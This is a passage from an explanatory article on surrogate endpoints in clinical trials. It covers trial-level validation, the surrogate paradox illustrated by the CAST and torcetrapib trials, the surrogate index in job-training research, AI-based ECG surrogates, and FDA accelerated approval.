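| 4 | 80% | +40 | +4.8 | +0.8 |

Within every group, on drug or placebo, patients whose tumours shrink live 12 months longer than the rest. If survival otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 4 months, the correlation between shrinkage and survival is between 0.77 and 0.83 in each group. But across the trials, the correlation between the drugs' effects on shrinkage and their effects on survival is only 0.13, for a trial-level R² of 0.02. The toxicity doesn't weaken the correlation within a group because it affects everyone on the same drug equally, so it shows up only in comparisons between drug and placebo.

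*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a real example, pathological complete response in breast cancer, which means that pathologists find no remaining tumour in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. Patients who reached it had later relapse, death or similar events at less than half the rate of patients who did not (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on this response barely predicted its effect on those events.

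| Surrogate and outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response and event-free survival, breast cancer | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Disease-free and overall survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free and overall survival, colorectal cancer, older trials | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free and overall survival, colorectal cancer, newer trials | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

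Besides side effects and differences between patients, Buyse and colleagues give a third reason why complete response failed as a surrogate, which is that doctors see the result and act on it. If they treat patients who still have a tumour more aggressively, those patients may live as long as the others, and a drug that produced fewer complete responses can end with the same survival as the drug it was compared with. Even a surrogate that affects survival can lose its trial-level association with survival this way.

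Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, passed the test as a surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, a common subtype with its own targeted drugs. After surgery, it takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die, so using the surrogate could cut the length of a trial by half. Part of the association between the two measures is built in, because a death counts as an event in both. The result also leaves out one outlying trial.

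Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% interval for R² is at least 0.72, and as invalid if that end is 0.49 or less. Disease-free survival would rate only as medium, since its interval begins at 0.67. Using the lower end favours surrogates tested in many trials, which seems right. With only four trials, such as the invented trials, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.95 to 0.97.

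The Daniels and Hughes method fits a line to the effects and allows for scatter around it:

b_j ~ Normal(c + d·a_j, τ²)

A useful surrogate has a nonzero slope d. The intercept c should be zero, since otherwise treatments that leave the surrogate unchanged would still be expected to change the outcome. A perfect surrogate would also have τ = 0, so every trial would fall exactly on the line.

### What a trial-level correlation can miss

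Researchers can only estimate a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome from a limited number of patients, and the errors in the two estimates are related. Suppose that several drugs do nothing. In some trials, the treated group will have healthier patients by luck and will do better on both the surrogate and the outcome. If the surrogate and the outcome have a correlation of 0.8 across patients, the estimated effects will also have a correlation of about 0.8 across trials. Researchers can therefore mistake an individual-level association for a trial-level one.

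Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, call the multi-trial approach the gold standard and set out the correction it needs:

covariance of true effects = covariance of estimated effects − average covariance of the errors

This works if the estimates and their error sizes are right on average. The researcher also has to assume that the trials are a random sample from some population of trials, which no one can check. It may not be clear what that population is. In their example, Stijven and Gilbert define it as all the large COVID-19 vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021.

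Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated trials of cancer screening to test how misleading uncorrected correlations can be. The surrogate for deaths from cancer was the number of cancers found at an advanced stage. In one version, screening saved lives only by catching cancers earlier, so the surrogate was perfect. The trial-level correlation was 0.61, which most reviewers would class as weak. In another version, screening moved cancers to an earlier stage but had no effect on deaths, so the surrogate was worthless. The correlation was still 0.41, which must have come from related errors of the kind just described.

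The simulation helps explain why three recent reviews, of 33, 39 and 57 real screening trials, reached very different conclusions about the same surrogate. Deaths from a particular cancer are rare even in large screening trials, so the errors are large compared with the effects. Drug trials in advanced cancer have far more deaths per patient, so their correlations are probably more trustworthy.

Sasieni and colleagues also object that a correlation in past trials may not hold in the next one. Their example of a surrogate is attendance, the share of invited people who turn up for screening. Higher attendance could correlate with larger reductions in deaths across a set of similar trials. But if a new trial had excellent attendance and enormous delays in diagnosing people who test positive, attendance would predict a benefit that did not occur. They recommend supporting a surrogate with causal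 reasoning and a series of smaller studies of what could go wrong, while continuing to track deaths.

The colorectal cancer figures suggest that a surrogate can become less reliable as treatment changes. Progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, was an almost perfect trial-level surrogate when patients had few options after their first treatment stopped working. As more effective later treatments became available, what happened after progression mattered more, and R² fell from 0.98 to 0.46. A surrogate's validity is therefore specific to a type of treatment and a period, and researchers need to test it again when either changes.

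Researchers can also combine several measurements into one surrogate. Stijven and Gilbert had only six independent vaccine trials, so choosing the combination with the highest trial-level correlation would overfit badly. They instead pool the much larger number of patients and train a model to predict the outcome from all the measurements and the patients' initial characteristics. They then test that prediction, called a surrogate index, as if it were a single surrogate. If the treatment affects the outcome only through the measurements, and the measurements predict the outcome in the same way in every trial, the index has a perfect trial-level correlation. Margueritte and colleagues point out that regulators generally won't accept an endpoint that depends on patients' initial characteristics, because a company could influence the result by choosing certain patients.

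### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² doesn't tell a researcher what to conclude from a new trial. The surrogate threshold effect does, by giving the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true outcome with reasonable confidence. The researcher fits the line from past trials, draws a 95% prediction interval around it, and finds where the interval first excludes zero benefit. With enough trials to make the line itself certain, the threshold is roughly

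(1.96τ − c)/d

Suppose c is zero, τ is 1 month, and predicted survival rises by 0.1 months for each additional percentage point of patients whose tumours shrink. The threshold is then about 20 points. A drug that shrinks tumours in 15 percentage points more patients than placebo has a predicted gain of 1.5 months, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5 months, so the drug could still shorten survival. Halving τ would halve the threshold. The four invented trials have no threshold, because even a drug that shrank every tumour would have a prediction interval that includes shorter survival.

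Cancer researchers usually state the threshold as a hazard ratio, which is below 1 if an event happens at a lower rate under the new treatment. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* (2026) defines the threshold as the hazard ratio for progression at which the upper end of the prediction interval for the hazard ratio for death reaches 1.

The threshold is practical because researchers can compare it with the effects that treatments have on the surrogate. A surrogate may have a fairly high R² and still be useless if no drug has ever come close to its threshold. But the threshold has the same weaknesses as the line it is derived from, including that the next drug might not resemble the earlier ones. Reaching the threshold also predicts only that the benefit is greater than zero, and Weir and Taylor note that the bodies that pay for treatments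 need to know how large it is.

### Principal surrogacy

Frangakis and Rubin took a different approach in 2002 to the problem that patients with the same surrogate result may not be comparable. Each patient has two potential surrogate results, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1). A principal surrogate is one for which the treatment has no effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate it leaves unchanged. Formally, for every value s,

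P(Y(1) | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(Y(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s)

This property is called causal necessity because the treatment can change the outcome only if it changes the surrogate. The comparison is fair because it is between patients of the same kind.

No one ever sees both potential results for the same patient, so researchers need further assumptions. For example, a patient whose tumour shrinks on the drug might or might not have improved on placebo. According to *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015), some single-trial methods assume that S(0), the surrogate's value without treatment, is the same for everyone. That is reasonable for antibodies to a new virus, which people have only after exposure or vaccination, but not for tumour shrinkage. Margueritte and colleagues add that even infinitely many randomized trials could not show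 how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related within individual patients.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim raised a more basic objection, that a surrogate can satisfy the definition and still be useless for prediction, or fail to satisfy it and still predict well. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) summarizes this objection.

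| Patients | Share | Survival on placebo | Survival on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrinks on either | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Tumour shrinks only on the drug | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Tumour shrinks on neither | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The drug increases by 20 percentage points the share of patients whose tumours shrink, but it doesn't affect anyone's survival. Tumour shrinkage still counts as a principal surrogate, because the drug has no effect on survival in patients whose tumour result it doesn't change. The definition of a principal surrogate doesn't require causal sufficiency, the condition that changing the surrogate must change the outcome. Tumour shrinkage would fail Prentice's criterion, because among patients whose tumours shrink, 70% survive on the drug and 80% on placebo.

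In a hypothetical opposite case, stronger drugs in a family shrink more tumours and also improve survival more, by the same amount for every patient, whether or not their tumour responds. Patients whose tumours are unaffected still benefit, so tumour shrinkage does not meet the definition of a principal surrogate. Across trials, however, the effect on tumours perfectly predicts the effect on survival, which is all a drug developer needs. Principal surrogacy is therefore more useful for understanding how a treatment works than for deciding whether to trust the surrogate in the next trial. Like Prentice's criterion, it also doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse.

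### How surrogates in use fare

*The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 36 articles that had tested cancer surrogates at the trial level. Of the 65 correlations with overall survival, 34 were low (0.7 or less), 16 were medium and 15 were high (0.85 or more). At a correlation of 0.7, the surrogate accounts for about half of the variation in treatment effects on survival, and more than half of the correlations were no higher than that. The evidence was also incomplete, because only five studies tried to include unpublished trials, and those five could use only 352 of 684 eligible trials.

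There is even less evidence for surrogates in other chronic diseases. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), led by Joshua Wallach, examined 37 surrogates that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists as acceptable for drug trials. For 22 of them, Wallach's team found no published meta-analysis of trials that related effects on the surrogate to effects on any clinical outcome. For the other 15, the team found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 surrogate-outcome pairs. Of the 59 pairs with a reported correlation or R², only 10 had at least one high result. Joseph Ross, a co-author, still called some of the surrogates strong in an interview with Craven (2024), in *Study*, including a breathing test for chronic lung disease.

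A surrogate can have supporting evidence even without a meta-analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that FDA officials say they also weigh biological mechanisms, laboratory and population studies, and the agency's own analyses of trial data. But the published list doesn't specify the evidence for each surrogate, so outsiders can't judge it.

A low correlation does not always mean a bad surrogate, either. *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* (2024), a meta-analysis of 12 trials, found a trial-level R² of 0.10 between complete response and survival. Complete response rates differed by at most 10 percentage points between treatment groups, and with so little variation, a relationship would be hard to detect even if the surrogate were good. The 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.75, which would be a fairly strong link between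 more responses and fewer deaths, to 0.32, which would link more responses to more deaths.

Health agencies often accept weaker evidence. Weir and Taylor describe three levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest: biological plausibility, an association between the surrogate and the final outcome across patients, and an association between treatment effects on the two in randomized trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) examined 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates. Evidence from randomized trials supported 11 of them, and the appraisals gave a measure of association with the final outcome for only six.

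Trials with surrogate endpoints also tend to report better results. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in leading medical journals, in which 62% of trials using surrogates found a benefit, compared with 37% of those using outcomes that matter to patients. The effects on surrogates were 28% to 48% larger on average. The two groups of trials tested different treatments, and surrogates may respond sooner and more strongly. Even so, readers who treat the effect on a surrogate as the size of the benefit to patients will usually overestimate that benefit.

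HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is a well-known example of a successful surrogate. The first HIV drugs won approval by raising counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025). Viral load later became the standard measure in HIV trials, after drug combinations that suppressed the virus also sharply reduced AIDS and deaths. The virus causes the disease and the drugs act directly on the virus, so viral load has fewer ways to diverge from the outcome than tumour shrinkage does. Researchers still have to track side effects separately, because a drug could suppress HIV while damaging the heart, and viral load would not show the damage.

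Since 2024, trial researchers have also had reporting standards for surrogates. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* covers the plans written before a trial, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* covers the published results. Both extend checklists that medical journals already use. Under these standards, researchers should state that an endpoint is a surrogate and give the evidence for its validity, so readers can see whether that evidence comes from comparing patients or from comparing treatments.

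## How a treatment can improve the surrogate and harm the patient

A surrogate can exaggerate a treatment's benefit or show a benefit when the treatment is killing people. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the second error the surrogate paradox. They define it as a case where the treatment improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse.

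Other researchers use a looser definition, in which a better surrogate only has to be associated with a better outcome (for example, *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*). Researchers usually face this version in practice, because they can observe the association but seldom know how much of it is causal.

### Three causes

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions. The treatment may harm patients without acting through the surrogate, something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment may improve the surrogate in people who don't benefit from that improvement.

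In the simplest case, the treatment also harms the patient in a way that doesn't affect the surrogate. Suppose each unit of increase in the surrogate improves the outcome by 0.5 units. A treatment that raises the surrogate by 10 units should then improve the outcome by 5. If it also does 7 units of separate damage, the net effect is −2. Measuring the surrogate more precisely doesn't help, because it rises by 10 however large the separate damage is.

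A common cause can make a harmful surrogate look beneficial. Suppose good general health adds 10 units to a blood marker and 8 years to a person's life, while each unit of the marker shortens life by 0.1 years. Healthy people then have markers 10 units higher than frail people and live 7 years longer, so a high marker looks beneficial. But a drug that raises everyone's marker by 10 units shortens everyone's life by a year. This is a paradox only in the looser sense, because raising the marker was never beneficial.

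The paradox can also occur without side effects or a common cause, if people differ in how they respond. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 1 unit in 60% of patients, and each unit of increase worsens their outcome by 1 unit. In the other 40%, the treatment changes nothing, although raising the surrogate by 1 unit would improve their outcome by 5 units.

| Patients | Effect of treatment on surrogate | Value of one unit of surrogate | Effect of treatment on outcome |
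|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 40% | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Average | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted gain of 0.84, but the real effect is a loss of 0.6. This could happen with a drug that lowered blood pressure mainly in frail people, who then had more falls, and did little for the people whose high blood pressure was dangerous.

Chen and colleagues give an example that combines a common cause with differences between people. Yin and colleagues reproduce it in their work on excluding the paradox. In the example, an imaginary drug for irregular heartbeat affects survival only by controlling the heartbeat, and a hidden characteristic divides patients into two groups.

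| Share of patients | Heartbeat controlled without the drug | Heartbeat controlled with it | Survival if not controlled | Survival if controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The drug increases the share of patients with a controlled heartbeat by 62 percentage points, and control improves survival by 30 points on average. Yet overall survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%. Almost everyone who gains control belongs to the larger group, where control has little effect on survival, while some of the patients who need control to survive lose it because of the drug. Within each group, survival changes in the same direction as control, so a researcher who could identify the groups would see no paradox.

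### CAST

People who survive a heart attack often have extra, premature heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Survivors with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients had to have at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before the main comparison, every patient took one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, so that doctors could see which suppressed the premature beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that 2,309 patients had entered this stage by March 1989. The drugs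 suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them, and only those patients were then randomly assigned to either a drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they were taking.

*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* recounts that the board monitoring the trial's safety reviewed the interim results on April 11, 1989, and was surprised to find that patients on encainide or flecainide were dying more often than those on placebo. The organizers stopped both drugs that month. In the final count, reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

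| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after one year, compared with 95% of those on placebo. If the drugs made no difference to survival, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

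The drugs almost certainly caused the deaths, but CAST didn't test how. The best explanation is that they harmed patients through an effect separate from their effect on the surrogate. Both drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. Slowing the signal in a damaged heart can set off a fatal rhythm even as it prevents harmless extra beats. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that researchers attribute the deaths to scarred heart muscle and remaining areas of poor blood supply. Only 19% of CAST's patients had had a procedure to open a blocked artery, and another 19% had had bypass surgery.

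In Chen and colleagues' example, people die because the drug makes their heartbeat less controlled. That explanation is unlikely for CAST because, during the selection stage, its doctors had already seen the drug suppress premature beats in every patient they randomized. The example would predict a small benefit among patients selected this way, so it is a poor model of CAST. However, suppression may have worn off later in some patients. The trial also can't separate the effect of fewer premature beats from the drugs' other effects, which would require a way to suppress the beats without the drugs.

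A common cause probably explains why doctors expected a benefit. A badly damaged heart produces more premature beats and is also more likely to stop, so the beats could predict death without causing it. In CAST, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of arrhythmia than patients whose beats resisted treatment. A doctor who compared the two groups would have concluded that suppression worked, but the first group did better mainly because their hearts were healthier.

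Estimates of the total harm outside the trial are much less certain. Yin and colleagues repeat a claim that flecainide led to more than 50,000 deaths. That figure depends on how many people took the drug and how closely they resembled CAST's patients, which the trial can't show. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since been too cautious with the drug, because they apply CAST's result to people with thickened hearts or stable coronary disease, whom the trial didn't study. If the harm depends on scarring and blood supply, the drug's effect on survival could differ between patients even when its effect on premature beats is the same.

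### ILLUMINATE

The second trial tested torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raises high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, often called good cholesterol. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others.

The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers low-density lipoprotein (LDL), or "bad", cholesterol. Half, chosen at random, also took torcetrapib, and the rest took a placebo. Philip Barter and colleagues reported the results in 2007. After a year, patients on torcetrapib had 72% more HDL and 25% less LDL than when they started, both large changes in the direction doctors wanted.

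Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on torcetrapib. In that group 93 patients died, compared with 59 in the other. The estimated death rate was 58% higher, with a 95% interval from 14% to 119%, so it is clearer that deaths increased than by how much. The rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, was 25% higher.

Torcetrapib had side effects that could account for some of the harm. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg on average, increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and lowered potassium. Among patients on the drug, those whose potassium fell by more than the median were more likely to die. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because Barter and colleagues looked for the pattern only after seeing the deaths, and sicker patients may also lose more potassium.

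Later drugs that block the same protein help separate the explanations. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 30% without torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, and in a trial of nearly 16,000 patients it neither prevented heart attacks nor caused extra deaths. Anacetrapib doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events by about 9%, but it also lowered LDL, and the researchers who ran its trial thought the fall in harmful cholesterol could explain the benefit. Torcetrapib's harm therefore probably came from effects specific to that drug, while the lack of benefit suggests that HDL is mostly a sign of good health rather than a cause. This explanation is somewhat firmer than the one for CAST because other drugs changed the same surrogate with different results.

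Neither trial is a clear case of a treatment that improved the surrogate in the wrong people. But trial results are group averages, so an unrecognized case of this kind would look much like separate harm.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

If none of VanderWeele's three causes is present, a treatment that improves the surrogate can't make the outcome worse. To rule them out, a researcher would have to know that the treatment does no separate harm, that nothing else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, and that the treatment improves the surrogate in the people whose outcome depends on it. Other criteria replace some of this knowledge with data.

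Wu and colleagues proposed one in 2011, which Ma and colleagues summarize. Let f(s, t) be the average outcome of patients with surrogate value s, where t is 1 for those on the treatment and 0 for the others. The criterion has two parts:

1. The average outcome improves, or at least doesn't worsen, as the surrogate rises, in either the treated or the untreated group.
2. At every surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

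To see why this works, suppose the first part holds for untreated patients, and write S₁ and S₀ for the surrogate with and without treatment. Then

average outcome on treatment = average of f(S₁, 1) ≥ average of f(S₁, 0) ≥ average of f(S₀, 0) = average outcome without treatment

The first inequality follows from the second part of the criterion. The other holds because the treatment shifts the surrogate's whole distribution upward (a higher average isn't enough) and outcomes improve as the surrogate rises. The argument holds whether or not the surrogate causes the outcome.

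Checking the criterion requires outcomes for treated patients, and a researcher who has those can compare survival in the two groups directly. The criterion is useful mainly for applying an old trial's result to a new drug, which requires assuming that the new drug also satisfies the second part. The drugs in CAST almost certainly didn't. If fewer premature beats are a good sign, untreated patients with few of them should survive at least as well as the placebo group did, but patients whose beats the drugs had suppressed had worse survival than the placebo group.

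Yin and colleagues designed a test for the more common situation, in which nobody has outcomes for the new treatment. It covers yes/no surrogates and outcomes, and assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The researcher needs three things: surrogates and outcomes from untreated patients, surrogates from treated patients, and an estimate γ of how much changing the surrogate changes the outcome on average. The test excludes the paradox if γ is greater than the smaller of

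2·P(good outcome and good surrogate, untreated) + P(bad outcome and bad surrogate, untreated)

and

P(bad surrogate, treated) + P(good outcome and good surrogate, untreated)

The test is very hard to pass, as the earlier tumour example shows. On placebo, tumours shrank in 40% of patients, and 80% of those patients survived, compared with 50% of the rest. So 0.32 of placebo patients had both a good surrogate and a good outcome, and 0.30 had neither. If tumours shrink in 60% of patients on the drug, the two thresholds are 0.94 and 0.72. Survival differed by only 0.30 between placebo patients whose tumours shrank and the rest, so even if that whole difference is causal, γ is far below both thresholds.

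Even a drug that shrank every tumour would fail the test, because the lower threshold would be 0.32, slightly above 0.30. Survival could then fall from 62% to 60%. This would happen only if shrinkage determined whether patients survived when their tumours would shrink anyway, and slightly harmed those whose tumours shrink only on the drug. That combination is implausible, but the data don't exclude it. Yin and colleagues prove that whenever a treatment fails their test, some combination of this kind fits all the observed data. A researcher who wants more reassurance has to get it from biology or other trials.

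Ma and colleagues show that if a yes/no surrogate carries a treatment's whole effect, the share of individual patients whom the treatment harms can't exceed the share whose surrogate it worsens plus the share for whom a better surrogate is harmful. This limit doesn't hold if the surrogate has three or more levels. It also doesn't apply to a drug such as warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat but can cause fatal bleeding.

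### Predicting an outcome that nobody has measured yet

Economists face the same delay when they study schools or job programmes, whose effects on earnings can take decades to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several short-term measurements into one forecast of the long-term outcome. It uses data from an experiment that records the treatment and short-term results but not the long-term outcome, along with a separate observational sample that records both kinds of result but may not record who was treated.

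The researcher first uses the observational sample to build a surrogate index, the same kind of prediction that Stijven and Gilbert used for vaccine trials, then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the treated and control groups. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

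The forecast is correct under three assumptions:

1. Treatment in the experiment is random, or as good as random once the researcher adjusts for initial characteristics.
2. Once the short-term results and initial characteristics are known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome. This is Prentice's criterion applied to a set of surrogates.
3. People with the same short-term results and characteristics have the same long-term outcomes in both samples. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

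Using several measurements makes the second assumption more plausible. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a misleading headline gets clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website would reveal some of the difference between these clicks and those of interested buyers. Similarly, if a school programme teaches to a particular test, scores on several tests are less likely to mislead than scores on that test alone.

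Adding measurements doesn't remove the problem of a common cause. An index for torcetrapib that included HDL, LDL and blood pressure would have scored the drug lower for raising blood pressure, but higher for its large increase in HDL, based on an association that was probably not causal. An index built from the records of untreated heart attack survivors would have predicted that CAST's drugs would lengthen lives.

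Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in the two samples could contradict the three assumptions taken together. They also show that if the first and third assumptions hold, and the treatment changes the outcome by at most c among people with the same short-term results, the forecast is off by at most c. In the example with 7 units of separate damage, a researcher would need some reason beyond the surrogate to believe that c was small. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit and nothing is known about c, the error could be any size. The index still gives the treatment's effect on a weighted combination of short-term results, but that combination may no longer forecast anything.

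### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose long-term effects were already known. In the late 1980s, California randomly assigned welfare recipients to Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), which helped people find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 were controls. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

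The researchers then set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them. They built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The table compares the index with a simpler forecast that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
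|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the programme's nine-year effect. The simpler forecast was almost double that effect because the programme's effect faded. The index for earnings was also close, at $239 a quarter compared with a measured $249.

Since the researchers had the real outcomes, they could also check the second and third assumptions separately. After one quarter, people in the programme went on to work 5 points more than controls with the same short-term results, so the surrogates missed most of the effect. By the sixth quarter this gap shrank to 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. But comparability did not hold. With six quarters of data, people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than similar people elsewhere, a difference of three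 standard errors.

This failure probably didn't ruin the forecast, because the difference affected both groups in Riverside. If the index is 1.1 points too high for everyone, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts the control group's average from the programme group's. An error that depended on the short-term results would not cancel. For instance, if jobs that people found quickly ended sooner in Riverside than elsewhere, the index would have overstated the programme's effect.

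The test was also easier than most medical uses would be, because employment in the first 18 months is an early part of the outcome, whereas HDL is not part of survival. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already had the long-term results. Someone who stopped after two quarters would have predicted half the real effect, with a standard error of only 0.2 points. Athey and colleagues recommend building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, which would at least show where the method has worked before.

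### Two extensions from 2026

Margueritte and colleagues look for a single score that a trial could use directly in place of the outcome. They calculate it only from measurements taken after treatment, which avoids regulators' objection to endpoints that use patients' initial characteristics. An ordinary regression of outcomes on those measurements can reward a marker that shares a common cause with the outcome. They instead choose the score f that minimizes the average of

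(effect on the outcome − effect on f)²

across patients with different initial characteristics.

In the example with two kinds of patient, a regression that ignored the difference between them would assign +1.4 to each unit of the surrogate and predict a benefit. If a researcher could tell the two kinds apart before treatment, scoring each unit at −1 would match the real effects exactly, because the treatment raises the surrogate only in the people it harms. But that score would be badly wrong for another drug that raised the surrogate in the other 40% of patients. The method therefore assumes that the treatment changes the measurements in the trial as it did in the earlier data. It also still assumes that the treatment has no separate effect on the outcome. In simulations and one real experiment, its scores predicted treatment effects better than established methods did.

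In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) use an AI model's predictions as the surrogate. They train the model on untreated patients to predict an outcome such as heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then apply it to ECGs taken before and after treatment. If the ECGs are two years apart, the model predicts seven years ahead from the earlier one and five years ahead from the later one, so both predictions are for the same date. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated treatment effect.

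Researchers can test some of the assumptions by checking whether the training data include ECGs like those of treated patients, and whether adding an older ECG improves the prediction. They can't test in the same way whether the treatment changes the relationship between the ECG and the disease. A model could predict heart failure very accurately in untreated patients and still miss a drug's harm if the harm doesn't show on an ECG, or changes it in a way that was absent from the training data. Assuming that the relationship stays the same is safer if the AI only automates an existing measurement, such as a pathologist's reading of a tissue sample, but that measurement may itself be a poor surrogate for survival.

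When researchers can't justify the assumptions, Dean and colleagues correct the estimate with a small number of real outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that a drug will reduce deaths by 4 percentage points. If deaths in a random sample of treated patients are 3 points higher than the model predicted from their later ECGs, the corrected benefit is 1 point. This correction accounts for separate harm even if no one has identified its cause. But the forecast of what would have happened without the drug still comes from the model. Researchers also have to follow the sample for five years before they can correct an estimate of deaths within five years.

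## Where regulators relied on surrogates that failed

Pfizer counted deaths before it asked for approval, so torcetrapib never went on sale. Encainide and flecainide went on sale because the FDA approved them before CAST began, on evidence that they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Regulators who accept a surrogate have to decide how much evidence it needs and what to do if a drug later fails to improve the true outcome. Since 1992 the FDA has had a formal route for approving drugs on surrogates, called accelerated approval, and researchers now have three decades of cases to count.

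### How accelerated approval works

During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, patients were dying before a trial that counted deaths could finish, and activists pressed the FDA to release promising drugs earlier. The agency responded by creating accelerated approval, as Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. By the end of June 2025, its main drug centre had approved 333 applications this way, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

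The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets out the legal standard for accelerated approval. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and affect either a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" or an early clinical result that is likely to predict death or permanent harm. The FDA also considers how severe and rare the condition is and whether other treatments exist. Ordinary approval requires an effect on the outcome itself or on a surrogate that researchers have studied extensively, so accelerated approval is for surrogates without that support. The standard doesn't set a minimum trial-level R² or any other numerical threshold. Some of these drugs are bound to fail, and a standard strict enough to prevent every failure would probably also exclude drugs that work.

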